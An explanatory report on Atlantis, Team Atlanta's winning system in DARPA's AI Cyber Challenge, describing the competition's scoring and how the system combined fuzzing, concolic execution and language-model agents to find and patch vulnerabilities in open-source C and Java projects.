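# Atlantis, the system that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and what it showed about combining language models with fuzzing

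## The competition and how it scored a system

Atlantis is a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in other software without human help. Team Atlanta built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). The team's members come from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Atlantis won the final in August 2025, and the team received $4 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

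DARPA held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, in which systems worked on simplified programs for an artificial computer. AIxCC used real open-source software and gave every team access to commercial language models. Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor and a vice president of Samsung Research, told Georgia Tech (2025) that the team had started out as "AI skeptics". Atlantis runs language models alongside older methods of testing software. Anyone can inspect its code through AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, which links to the code of all seven finalists.

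### From a bug to a patch

Fuzzing starts with a harness, a small program that feeds an input to the part of the software under test, such as the text extractor of a PDF library. A fuzzer runs the harness on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Most fuzzers start from a few valid inputs, called seeds, change some bytes at random and measure which parts of the code each new input reaches. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection of seeds, called the corpus, to be changed further. This measurement relies on instrumentation, extra code that the compiler adds when it builds the program.

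Many errors do not crash a program. C code that reads one byte past the end of a buffer, for example, often continues with a wrong value. A sanitizer is a run-time check that stops the program when a given kind of error occurs, so the fuzzer can detect it. An input that makes the program fail is a proof of vulnerability, because anyone can run it again and see the failure.

A patch changes the source code to remove the bug while preserving the program's intended behavior. The proof of vulnerability is also used to test the patch, because a patched program that still fails on it has not been repaired. Sanitizers and proofs both serve as oracles, which are automatic checks of whether an input triggers a bug or a patch fixes it. These checks are imperfect. Team Atlanta calls a patch that passes this test only "likely correct", since a patch that wraps a Java program in code that catches and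 ignores every exception would also pass.

Fuzzing stalls on structured inputs and strict conditions. A program that reads PDF or XML checks the format first, and a random change usually breaks the format, so the fuzzer keeps testing the same few lines of error handling. If the code compares four input bytes with one fixed value, a random guess passes about once in four billion tries, and the coverage measurement doesn't show whether guesses are getting closer.

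Concolic execution handles strict conditions well. It runs the program on a real input, collects each branch condition as a formula over the input bytes, and uses a solver to find bytes that would send the program down the other branch. It solves the four-byte comparison immediately. Structured inputs are harder because a valid document has to satisfy many such conditions at once.

A language model can read the parser's source code, work out the format and write a script that produces valid files. It can also reason about conditions that are awkward to express as formulas. The model may well be wrong, but running the harness on its answer takes little computation and shows whether it is. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final based on its database and the teams' code, lists text patterns, URL encoding and compressed data among the obstacles that stopped plain fuzzing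 and that the finalists' systems overcame. (Its authors include members of Team Atlanta and two rival teams, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition.)

### The road to the final

Forty-two teams entered, through either an open track or one for small businesses (Woeste, *Hack to the Future*). They competed in a semifinal in August 2024 on five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika (Openwall, 2024). The teams together found 22 of the 59 vulnerabilities inserted for the semifinal and patched 15, according to DARPA's programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final.

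Atlantis also found a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that nobody had inserted. A user creating a text-search table can pass options as pairs, each a name followed by a value. The code stepped through the list two entries at a time and read each value without checking that it existed. Given the name `case_sensitive` and nothing after it, the code read one entry past the end of the list, found a zero, used it as a memory address and crashed. Only a well-formed SQL statement reaches this code, so the bug is a small example of why structured inputs are hard for fuzzers.

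The repair is more instructive than the bug, which the team concedes a human researcher might call trivial. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the crash log and the faulty function with one simple prompt. The model proposed a check for the zero, which stops the crash but still lets the function read past the end. Such a patch is called semantically incorrect because it passes every automatic check but leaves the bug or changes the program's intended behavior. Atlantis's own patch checked that a next entry existed before reading it, and returned an error if not. Building the program and generating and validating the patch took about 15 minutes. SQLite's maintainers fixed the bug closer to its cause and, after a revision, made the function check at the start that the options came in pairs.

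The find earned no points because only inserted bugs counted in the semifinal, and Team Atlanta qualified on those. Google Project Zero (2024), a group of vulnerability researchers, said the find gave them the idea to test their own AI agent on SQLite. The agent then found an exploitable memory error there.

DARPA changed both rules for the final. Teams could score points for real bugs as they did for inserted ones, and they could earn points for a patch without proving the bug. Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier requirement to prove the bug had held back systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery.

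Three unscored exhibition rounds came first, between April and June 2025. According to *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the first round had two challenges with 48 hours for each. The third had 30 challenges, up to eight of them at once, with deadlines of 6 or 12 hours.

### The final

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for 142.7 hours. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. DARPA cut the teams off from their own cloud accounts when the round began, so a system that broke down had to recover by itself. The systems could reach little on the internet beyond the competition's servers, approved commercial language models and whatever was needed to build a project.

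Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing on Microsoft's Azure and $50,000 for model use. Any submission made after a team overspent either budget scored nothing. The work came in batches, with up to eight projects open at a time, so each system had to divide its budgets between the current batch and later ones.

The organisers took the challenge projects, all written in C or Java, from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. They wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, basing them on past ones, so that a language model could not recall them from its training data. The projects range in size from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

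OSS-Fuzz projects come with harnesses, build scripts and sanitizer settings, which spared the teams a good deal of work that a system would have to do on arbitrary software. The harnesses also determined what counted as a vulnerability. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines one as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness, so even a serious flaw scored nothing if no harness could reach it.

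Each challenge was either a full scan or a delta scan. In a full scan, the system had 12 hours to search the whole code base for bugs. In a delta scan, it received a code base and a proposed change, and had 6 hours to find bugs that the change introduced or exposed. The faulty code could predate the change, as long as the crash appeared only after the change was applied, for example because a new setting enabled previously unused code.

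Published counts for the final disagree. Kim and colleagues report 55 projects and 70 inserted vulnerabilities, while Zhang and colleagues report 48 scored projects and 63 vulnerabilities. The correct number of vulnerabilities is 63. DARPA also announced 70 at first, but according to an editor's note now on the announcement, the competition's administrator reviewed the figure and settled on 63. Five of the seven extra projects had no harness and never counted towards the score. Neither paper accounts for the other two. Carney already gave 53 projects at the award ceremony, which is the 48 plus those five, so 55 may be the number planned before the round. This report uses 48 scored projects (16 full scans and 32 delta scans) and 63 inserted vulnerabilities. Percentages that the technical report calculates from 70 vulnerabilities are too low.

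### The scoring

A system could earn points in four ways. The first two were submitting proofs of vulnerability and submitting patches. The third was assessing SARIF reports, which are static-analysis alerts in a standard format. The organisers sent these out during the round, and the system had to judge whether each one was correct, as some were false. The fourth was submitting a bundle, which links a proof, a patch and a SARIF report about the same bug.

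| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| SARIF judgment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full bundle | 7 | 5 |

The value of the first three fell linearly over time to half. A patch sent three hours into a six-hour delta scan was worth 4.5 points. Time for a SARIF judgment was counted from when the report went out. A bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus 3 points if it also included the right SARIF report, with no separate time penalty. A bundle with only a proof and a patch was therefore worth at most 4 points.

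That smaller bundle was the usual one, because the organisers sent only 13 SARIF reports in the whole final, five of them false. In that case, a bug that a system proved, patched and bundled was worth up to 12 points. The proof alone was worth 2, so a fuzzer that couldn't patch bugs, however good, could earn only a sixth of those points.

A system loses points for submitting a wrong bundle. The loss is at most 4 points, not the 7 that Zhang and colleagues give, because under DARPA's formula a wrong pairing forfeits the SARIF bonus before the bundle's score is made negative.

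The organisers tested patches more strictly than a team could on its own. They pooled the proofs of all seven teams with their own and grouped them by underlying vulnerability. A patch had to stop every crash in the pool for at least one vulnerability and pass functional tests the team might never have seen. A patch that blocked only the input its team's system had found would often fail.

The points for each challenge then went through a correction for accuracy:

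challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + SARIF + bundle)

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of correct submissions among those that counted for accuracy in that challenge, and the team's score is the sum over all challenges. With r = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so the system loses 0.01%. The loss rises to about 6% at r = 0.5, where the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, and to 13% at r = 0.4, where it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704. Below that, the multiplier falls quickly.

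Proofs that did not reproduce their crash counted against r, as did patches that did not build, fixed nothing or duplicated another patch. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not affect r, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test run. A second valid proof of the same bug did not affect r either, so waiting to submit a proof had no advantage, and all seven teams submitted each new one as soon as they had it.

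The multiplier, which DARPA meant to discourage brute-force guessing, is milder than Kim and colleagues suggest. They describe it as severe, with any false submission doing significant damage to the score. Suppose a system has proved, patched and bundled one bug at full value, making three correct submissions and earning 12 points. One wrong patch would lower r to 0.75 and the score by about 0.05 points, while a correct patch for another bug would add at least 3. Nine wrong patches would lower r to 0.25 and the score by 3.8 points. Under this formula, a system that is mostly right does better by gambling occasionally than by never gambling, and only a system that submits a large number of guesses is penalised heavily. Team Atlanta chose to patch only bugs it had already proved, which was stricter than the multiplier alone required.

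## Finding vulnerabilities with fuzzers and language models together

Nobody could restart a system that broke down during the final, so Team Atlanta made robustness its first priority. Atlantis has three bug finders. Atlantis-C handles C and C++ projects, Atlantis-Java handles Java, and Atlantis-Multilang handles both, so two finders work on every project. Separate groups within the team built them, shared little code and deliberately made different technical choices. This approach, called N-version programming, makes the groups less likely to make the same mistake, so one failure should not stop the whole system.

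Atlantis-C and Multilang differ most in how they build the software under test. Atlantis-C compiles each harness in seven variants for its different fuzzers and analyses. The extra instrumentation makes its fuzzers faster and guides them better, but an unusual build script can break it. Multilang stays close to the standard OSS-Fuzz build. It also makes one build to measure coverage and another for concolic execution, and has a substitute for each if the build fails. The team's description of Multilang as using no instrumentation at build time is therefore a slight overstatement.

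Multilang also relies more on language models. Its limits on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4 let it process three times as much text per minute as either Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java. It also received 37.1% of the $50,000 model budget, compared with 18.6% for each of the others, but it had to spread its share over projects in both languages. For any single project, the allocation rule that Kim and colleagues describe gives equal amounts to Multilang and the C or Java finder.

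### Keeping the fuzzers running

Atlantis-C first uses a fuzzer that the team wrote with LibAFL, a library for building fuzzers. This fuzzer is fast but sometimes crashes. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, is more stable. The slowest, libFuzzer, is the most reliable, because OSS-Fuzz uses it by default and the organisers had tested their projects with it. Atlantis-C works in 20-minute periods. If the LibAFL fuzzer aborts more than ten times in one period, the system restarts the harness under AFL++, and if that fails too, under libFuzzer. The team at first gave fuzzers only a short time to start, but this rejected harnesses that were merely slow, so fuzzers now have a whole period to start.

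The short periods also help with allocating machines. Atlantis-C gets at most 15 per project, and Wireshark has 47 harnesses. In a delta scan, many harnesses cannot reach the changed code, so fuzzing them wastes machine time. Precise static analysis can identify them, but it took several hours on SQLite, and on curl it wrongly ruled out harnesses that could reach the code. Atlantis-C therefore starts with a quicker check. It builds each harness before and after the change with aggressive optimisation, which makes the compiler delete code that can never run. If the two binaries are identical, the compiler has deleted everything the change touched, and the system drops that harness. Slower analyses run alongside the fuzzers, and their results affect later periods.

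Different fuzzers get stuck in different places, so they benefit from sharing inputs. A component called the ensembler collects inputs from all the fuzzers, the model-based generators and Multilang. It runs each input and sends those that reach new code back to all of these sources. If one fuzzer gets past a format check, the others can start from its input. The ensembler limits each run to one second so that slow inputs don't delay the rest. It retries slow inputs when it has spare capacity, because an input that hangs the program for long enough (25 seconds by default) can count as a proof of vulnerability. Atlantis-Java has a similar component.

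### Where the model assists a fuzzer

Language models add to this loop in several ways, which Team Atlanta groups by how much it trusts the model. It trusts the model least in the "LLM-augmented" category, where a model helps an ordinary fuzzer with something the fuzzer does badly.

For example, a language model helps choose the fuzzer's first seeds. Before the competition, the team collected inputs from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as SQL queries and HTML documents. For a new project, the model examines the harness to work out what kind of input it expects, then picks the matching categories. If it chooses poorly, the fuzzer wastes some time at the start before discarding the seeds that reach no new code.

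DeepGenerator, which the C and Java groups developed together, writes new seeds. It is an agent, a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as code search and reading the results. The agent reads the harness and the code it calls, infers the input format and writes a Python script that generates inputs. For a delta scan, it first lists suspicious places in the change and aims the script at those. Another agent then rewrites the scripts based on measures such as coverage and error rate. Using scripts saves a lot of money because one request to the model can yield any number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that all six finalists that generated seeds with models had the models write Python scripts.

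The team tested DeepGenerator as a source of starting seeds for Java by comparing ten-minute fuzzing sessions with and without it. Coverage rose by more than 40% in over a fifth of the projects, with a maximum gain of about 2,952%, but most projects gained less than 40%. The sessions were too short to show how much of the advantage would remain after the 6 or 12 hours of a real challenge.

A third tool helps fuzzers that have stopped making progress. If no new seed appears for two minutes, the tool takes a recent one and records how the program processes it, including the chain of function calls and the values of variables in the deepest function reached. A language model uses this record to suggest changes to the seed. Kim and colleagues say that the changed seeds reach new branches, but they do not report how often this happens.

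For each function, Multilang also asks a model for a dictionary, a list of words or values that the fuzzer can insert into inputs. To find the values that a function compares its input with, it asks several times and keeps only those that appear in every answer, because a made-up value is unlikely to appear each time. But the dictionaries produced no verified proofs in the final.

### Hints about the input format

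In the second category, "LLM-opinionated", a model makes larger guesses and the system treats them as hints. The main example is Testlang, a language the team designed for describing input formats. A Testlang description lists the fields of an input, their types and the relations between them, such as a four-byte number that gives the length of the table that follows. A generator using the description can then change the table and update the number to match. The description can call a Python script for parts that are hard to describe, such as compressed data or checksums, and can use an existing generator for well-known formats such as XML.

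A component called the harness reverser writes these descriptions. It gives a model the harness, and the model requests more code as it traces how the program reads its input. The system checks each draft for errors and runs any scripts that come with it. The model must also predict which lines of code the resulting inputs will reach. Multilang compares this prediction with the measured coverage and returns the result to the model, which can correct the description. Fuzzing can start with a partial description, before the model has worked out the whole format.

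The generator follows the description in some inputs and deliberately violates it in others, for example by using a number outside the permitted range. Valid inputs get deeper into the program, and invalid ones test whether it handles errors properly.

If a model misunderstands the input format, the program rejects most of the inputs, which wastes some computation and model budget. Badly chosen seeds and useless mutations also waste resources. None of these mistakes makes Atlantis report a false bug, because it submits an input only after running the harness and observing a failure. Team Atlanta compares this to optimistic concurrency control in databases, where a transaction runs without locking the data and the database checks for conflicts before making the result permanent.

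Lost time still matters, since points decline as the deadline approaches. The argument also applies only to guesses that add inputs. In a delta scan, Atlantis-C uses a model to choose which changed lines matter, then disables harnesses that seem unable to reach them. A bad choice could disable the only harness that would have found the bug. To reduce this risk, Atlantis-C disables a harness for this reason only when another harness appears able to reach the same line.

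### Agents that direct the search

In the team's third category, "LLM-driven", a model decides which code to examine, what might be wrong with it and what input would prove it. Multilang does this with a chain of agents, which uses models more heavily than any other part of Atlantis.

The chain starts with an agent that reads the harness and lists the functions that receive its input. A second agent follows the calls from each of those functions and marks operations that look dangerous. Models sometimes invent functions or confuse two with the same name, so a helper looks up each name with conventional code-analysis tools and supplies the actual definition. For each marked operation, another agent examines the path leading to it and decides whether there is a real bug. If so, the agent lists the conditions an input must meet to reach the bug.

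Three more agents then write Python scripts to try to produce such an input. The first writes a script for a single input, runs it, and gets back the source code, marked to show which conditions the input met. It can revise the script over up to four rounds. The second writes a script that produces many variations, since any single attempt may narrowly miss. The third handles paths with too much code for a model to process at once. It works on one step, from one function to the next, and writes a script that modifies existing seeds to get past that step.

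Multilang's ordinary fuzzer also uses the list of conditions, favouring seeds that execute more of the listed lines. This is a simple form of directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen place in the code. Because the agents may have chosen the wrong place, the fuzzer selects seeds this way only half the time. A quarter of the time it picks at random from all seeds, and the remaining quarter it picks at random from seeds that reach at least one listed line.

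Here too, an imagined bug does not become a false submission. The larger risk is that an early agent overlooks a function and the later ones never examine it. Kim and colleagues give the example of Nginx, a web server. Its harness can communicate with the server through a network socket instead of calling its functions directly, so the first agent has few calls to follow. The ordinary fuzzers still test such code because they don't depend on the agents' judgment.

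Much of the agents' success came from human-written instructions. The team tested the agents on a version of Jenkins, an automation server, with 11 kinds of vulnerability and ten attempts at each. With the instructions in use after the second exhibition round, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36 of 110 attempts. With the final instructions, which explained each kind of vulnerability and what the sanitizer looks for, it succeeded in 95, and the cost fell from $8.05 to $3.99. For bugs that let an attacker reach files outside the intended directory, the new instructions did not help (3 of 10) until the team added a description of the file-upload library, which raised the result to 9 of 10. The team wrote the instructions for the same kinds of bugs that it tested, so the results are strong evidence that the instructions helped with known kinds but little evidence that they would help with unfamiliar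 ones.

### Concolic execution and directed fuzzing

Atlantis also uses concolic execution, and according to Zhang and colleagues it was the only finalist that did. The team first had to do a lot of work on the existing tools. SymCC, which adds concolic execution to C programs when they are compiled, failed on 161 of the 411 OSS-Fuzz projects the team tested it on, but on only two after the team repaired it.

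Library functions caused a further problem because SymCC has built-in descriptions of only 30 functions in the standard C library. When input data passes through a function without a description, the result may appear in the formulas as a fixed number, which the solver can't change. To detect this, the team ran a program on two different inputs, such as AAAA and BBBB, and compared the formulas. If a formula contained the code for A in one run and the code for B in the other, SymCC had treated an input byte as a fixed number. A language model then wrote a description of the function responsible, and the team repeated the comparison to check it.

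The team added 13 functions this way before the competition. It did not let Atlantis add more during the competition, partly because the comparison was slow and the model's descriptions often had errors that people had to correct by hand. A wrong description is worse than a bad seed because it can make every formula that involves the function wrong.

For Java, the team wrote a new engine inside a Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code, because existing tools supported only old versions of Java or failed on large applications. The engine can attach a formula to each value without changing the program under test. Starting from the seeds that an hour of fuzzing had produced, it increased branch coverage by about 9.5%, a useful gain, but one measured on only a single function of an Apache imaging library.

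Atlantis-C has its own directed fuzzer, Bullseye, built on AFL++. A model chooses target lines in the changed code for a delta scan, while the target for a full scan comes from a SARIF report. Many directed fuzzers discard routes that seem irrelevant and then get stuck on one route. Bullseye measures the distance to the target but also tracks how many landmarks across the program an input passes. This makes it more likely to approach the target by several routes, which may expose different bugs.

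The team compared Bullseye with plain AFL++ on 11 targets from the preparation rounds, running each fuzzer five times per target for nine hours. Bullseye was faster on seven targets and found more unique crashes on nine. But on nine of the targets, both fuzzers needed less than 15 minutes on average, so the choice between them would hardly matter in a six-hour challenge. The other two targets took longer. On one in the image library libtiff, Bullseye succeeded in four of five runs, taking over three hours on average, and AFL++ failed in all five. On one in libexif, each succeeded in three runs, Bullseye in 67 minutes and AFL++ in three hours.

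The final did not confirm this advantage. Only Atlantis and one other system used classic directed fuzzing, and Zhang and colleagues found no delta-scan bug that only those two discovered. They attribute the finalists' success at finding bugs in changed code mainly to language models.

### A worked example from Jenkins

One of the bugs the organisers inserted into Jenkins for the semifinal shows what each technique can do. It is a toy back door that lets anyone who knows a certain phrase run a command on the server.

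The harness reads a number from the input and uses it to choose a Jenkins function. It also splits part of the input into exactly three strings, one of which becomes the command. The chosen function checks that the web request contains a particular header. It then computes the SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, of the header's value and compares it with the hash of the phrase. If the two match and the command is not empty, the program runs the command. The call that runs it is a sinkpoint, Kim and colleagues' term for a call to a security-sensitive function. The sanitizer reports a vulnerability only if the program tries to run a command with a specific, harmless test name.

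Random mutation can make progress on the early checks. Jazzer, the usual fuzzer for Java, observes the values a program compares and can adjust its inputs to move towards them. This does not work for the hash, because changing a single letter of the header changes about half the bits of its hash. A phrase that is almost right therefore gives the fuzzer no more guidance than any other wrong one.

Concolic execution also has trouble with the hash check. The solver can easily find the right number, but to pass the check it would have to work backwards from a hash to a text that produces it, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible.

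The phrase is in the source code, and the program computes the expected hash from it a few lines above the check. A language model that reads those lines can conclude that the header must contain the phrase, without reversing the hash.

The example somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because a fuzzer with a dictionary of the program's text constants could also try the phrase, and a real secret would seldom be in plain text beside the check. Models also do worse when they must carry out a chain of transformations. In the final, all seven systems missed two curl bugs of this kind. The input had to pass through bit-level operations in one case, and through AES encryption and Base64 encoding in the other. Zhang and colleagues think that the models' errors accumulated over the steps and that tools for checking each step could help.

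Atlantis-Java treats reaching a sinkpoint and triggering the bug there as separate tasks. It first lists the sinkpoints in the project and removes those that an attacker cannot influence, for example because the command is fixed text. This left fewer than 100 sinkpoints in 95% of the team's test cases. The fuzzers then try to reach the remaining sinkpoints. When an input reaches one, Atlantis-Java saves it along with the chain of calls that led there, and other tools try to turn the input into a proof of vulnerability.

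One of its agents attempts both tasks. It finds the shortest path of calls from the harness to the sinkpoint, gives the code along that path to a model and asks for a script that produces an input. A debugger then shows how far the input got. The input's score is the number of locations it reached on the path, divided by the total plus one. The Jenkins path has five locations, so an input that fails the hash check reaches three of them and scores 3/6. One that reaches the sinkpoint with the wrong command scores 5/6, and only an input that triggers the sanitizer scores 1. The agent tells the model where the input stopped and tries again as long as the score improves. Using only the shortest path keeps the amount of code manageable, but it can miss bugs that need a longer path.

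In the Jenkins example, the hard part is reaching the sinkpoint. The command passes from the input to the call unchanged, so a fuzzer or a solver can change it to match the test name. Many other bugs are harder to trigger. The team fuzzed 42 Java vulnerabilities for eight hours each, with over 100 processor cores per harness. The fuzzers reached the sinkpoints of 31 but triggered only 15. For 9 of the 16 they reached but did not trigger, the input had to satisfy complicated conditions, such as being an XML document that the program would accept and convert into a particular kind of object.

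The team built a tool called ExpKit for such cases. It gives a language model the input that reached the sinkpoint, the relevant source code and a description of the vulnerability, and asks for an input that triggers the vulnerability. ExpKit solved 13 of the 16 cases, 6 of them with a single request to OpenAI's o1-preview. The team had studied these 16 failures when designing the tool, so the success rate on new bugs may well be lower. ExpKit also needs an input that has already reached the sinkpoint, so it could not help with the 11 vulnerabilities whose sinkpoints the fuzzers had not reached.

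## Repairing, checking and submitting

When a bug finder produces a crash, it sends the input to a manager program, which Atlantis starts separately for each challenge. The manager first reruns the input in a copy of the organisers' environment, because submitting one that doesn't cause a crash there would lower the system's accuracy. The tested program's exit code shows whether it was stopped by a sanitizer, ran too long or ran out of memory. In a delta scan, the manager also runs the input on the code from before the change, which must not crash.

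This check can reject real bugs. One bug that the organisers inserted into systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, so systems that ran it only once threw away valid proofs, as Zhang and colleagues found.

Next, the manager compares the crash with earlier ones, using the stack trace (the chain of function calls active when the program crashed) and extra rules for particular kinds of bug. If the crash looks new, the manager submits the proof and sends it to the patching system at the same time. Missing a duplicate does little harm at this stage because a second valid proof carries no penalty.

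Duplicate patches lower accuracy, so the patching system has a second, more reliable check for duplicates. It applies each earlier patch and replays the new crash. If an earlier patch stops the crash, the system treats the two crashes as one bug and writes no new patch. A bad patch that suppresses many kinds of error could therefore hide a different bug. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching system, found that wrong patches led the system to discard three proofs as duplicates in the final, but all three were in fact duplicates.

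It is not always clear what counts as one bug. Five inserted bugs in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, were in the same JSON-parsing function and differed only by line number, so methods that compare function names merged them. Atlantis had a proof for one of them, a wrong length check for the word "true". Its patch also corrected the checks for "false" and "null", so it fixed three inserted bugs.

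When a patch is ready, the patching system rebuilds the program with the organisers' unmodified scripts and replays the crash. It also checks that the patch changes only source code and does not touch the harness. The manager then tests the patch once more, submits it and bundles it with its proof, adding a SARIF report if one matches. Pairing is easy because the system writes each patch for a particular proof, and 35 of Atlantis's 36 counted bundles were correct.

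The logs from the final show 1,003 proofs of vulnerability, of which 118 passed verification and 151 were duplicates. They also show 47 patches, of which 41 passed. Kim and colleagues warn that unstable servers cut the logs short, and that the organisers later rejected some submissions that had passed. In their own analysis of the patching system, 48 patches were submitted, 42 passed and 31 earned points. The figures of 42 and 31 are probably more reliable, since *PatchIsland* gives them too.

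### Why the team used several patching agents

Team Atlanta first tried to build a single agent that could patch every kind of bug. According to the team's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, this agent became complex and brittle, and it handled one kind of bug well but often failed on others. The team then built several independent agents. The system can build and test each agent's patch separately, so only one agent needs to succeed. Voting wouldn't work, because two correct patches may have quite different text.

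Atlantis had eight patching agents in the final. The team built six and added two open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. Two of the eight ran with two different models each, so there were ten instances. The technical report describes only five of the six in-house agents.

MultiRetrieval, one of the strongest patching agents, focuses on finding the right code. It starts from the crash report, looks up the functions and types involved, and prompts a model to write a patch. If the patch fails, MultiRetrieval returns the error to the model, which can request more code before trying again.

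Vincent adds a step between diagnosing a bug and repairing it, in which the model lists rules that the program must always obey. Team Atlanta's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* illustrates this with a bug in nginx. When a request contains a second "Prefer" header, the code frees the memory that holds the first one but keeps the pointer to it. A third header makes it free the same memory again. The team's agents usually just cleared the pointer, which stops this crash. But in nginx, code that rejects a header is also supposed to end the request and return an error, and without that step the header could still cause a heap overflow. Vincent's list included a rule about responding consistently to invalid headers, and its patch cleared the pointer, ended the request and returned an error.

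Aider is a tool for programmers to use interactively, so it does not keep revising a patch on its own. It usually cost less than ten cents per bug in the team's tests. On 22 bugs the team collected after finishing the agents, MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 20. Aider fixed one of the two it missed, and Martian, another in-house agent, fixed the other. Martian limits each patch to a single function and, according to Team Atlanta's *Every Patch Agent has its Own Story (1)*, leaves wider repairs to the other agents.

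Builds limited how many agents could work at once. Every attempt at a patch requires a new build, and OSS-Fuzz's scripts keep their output in shared folders, so parallel builds on one machine can interfere with each other. Changing the scripts might have broken some unfamiliar project, so the team used four separate machines, each running its agents one after another. Agents that used the same model provider shared a machine to avoid exceeding the provider's rate limits. More reliable agents ran first, because Atlantis accepts the first patch that passes and would otherwise often take one from a faster but less reliable agent.

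Reusing compiled files cut build times for C projects by 55% on average, but the slowest Wireshark build still took 492 seconds, and Atlantis allowed only 30 minutes per bug. Zhang and colleagues found that MultiRetrieval could fix one Wireshark bug in the laboratory, but Atlantis did not fix it in the final because building the program took most of the time.

The measurements suggest that the variety of agents improved reliability more than repair skill. In *PatchIsland*, the whole system produced passing patches for 84 of 92 vulnerabilities from the competition's data. MultiRetrieval and another agent, Prism, each reached 84 alone with five runs. All five in-house agents tested, with five runs each, together reached 87. The first agent in the order accounted for 91% of the system's successes.

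The same paper credits the patching component of Trail of Bits' system with 57 of the 92 and that of Theori, another finalist, with 16. (Parts of the text swap the two figures, but the table and introduction both give them as here.) The test ran both components outside the systems they were built for. Theori had 20 correct patches in the final, so the figure of 16 probably reflects the component being taken out of its system more than its ability.

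The ensemble had 42 passing patches in the final, compared with 29 for MultiRetrieval, the best single agent. Kim and colleagues use this comparison to make a stronger claim for the ensemble, but it exaggerates the difference. MultiRetrieval often didn't get a turn because another agent had already succeeded, and the logs do not show which agent wrote five of the patches.

The gain in reliability from using several agents is easier to see. During the final, Martian failed when a code-navigation server did not start, and MultiRetrieval hit a rate limit, but other agents still produced patches. The program that coordinates the agents had no backup. It stopped at a broken symbolic link (one whose target doesn't exist) in systemd, and three bugs that Atlantis had proved went unpatched.

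### A model trained to find missing code

Large projects contain far more code than a model can read at once, so an agent has to choose which parts to show the model. After the semifinal, the team ran Aider 20 times on another nginx bug. Only 5 of the 20 patches compiled when the model had not seen the definitions of two data types the code used, compared with 18 when it had. This result led the team to build MultiRetrieval and later to train a model specifically to find such missing code.

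The team started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model reads a crash report and names functions or types to look up. It can request more after reading the results, for up to four rounds. A larger commercial model, GPT-4.1 in the team's tests, then writes the patch. The small model receives a reward for requests in the correct format, and a further reward if the patch compiles, preserves the program's functionality and stops the crash. These rewards let the team train the model without examples of good lookups.

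The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares 12 attempts at the same bug:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt's choices more likely in future. Suppose one attempt earns a reward of 1 and the other eleven earn 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.3 and the others about −0.3, so a single success has a large effect. If all twelve earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This fits the team's results, in which average rewards rose in jumps and attempts at some bugs earned no reward for long periods.

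There is little evidence that the fine-tuned model helped. The team trained it on only seven bugs, and learning new ones made it worse at earlier ones. It worked only for C, and late changes to the competition's rules shortened the training. Kim and colleagues report that later versions led to fewer patches that failed to compile, but their chart doesn't give a success rate. Atlantis was the only finalist to use a model that its team had fine-tuned, but the per-agent results for the final don't list that model.

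### Patching with and without a proof

Atlantis patches a bug only after proving it. Theori and two other finalists also patched some suspected bugs without a proof, which can work when a bug is easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. Theori waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch and considered how well its patches for proven bugs had done. In a delta scan, a 45-minute wait lowers a patch's value only from 6 points to about 5.6.

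Theori's submissions were 44.4% accurate overall, compared with 91.3% for Team Atlanta. If the scoring formula used these overall rates, the multipliers would be:

Team Atlanta: 1 − (1 − 0.913)⁴ ≈ 0.9999

Theori: 1 − (1 − 0.444)⁴ ≈ 0.90

If the multiplier applied to each team's overall rate, Team Atlanta would lose almost nothing and Theori about 9.5%. It actually applies to each challenge separately, and Team Atlanta lost 0.4 points (0.1%) and Theori 16.3 points (7.2%). Theori lost less than its overall rate implies because many of its errors were concentrated in a few challenges, and the penalty on a challenge can't exceed the points scored on it. But without the penalty, Theori would have finished second.

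These figures are weak evidence against patching without a proof. Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were correct, but Zhang and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. About 21 of its 55 counted proofs were also wrong, which is unrelated to patching. At least one patch without a proof seems to have succeeded, since Theori earned points for a bundle that contained only a patch and a SARIF report.

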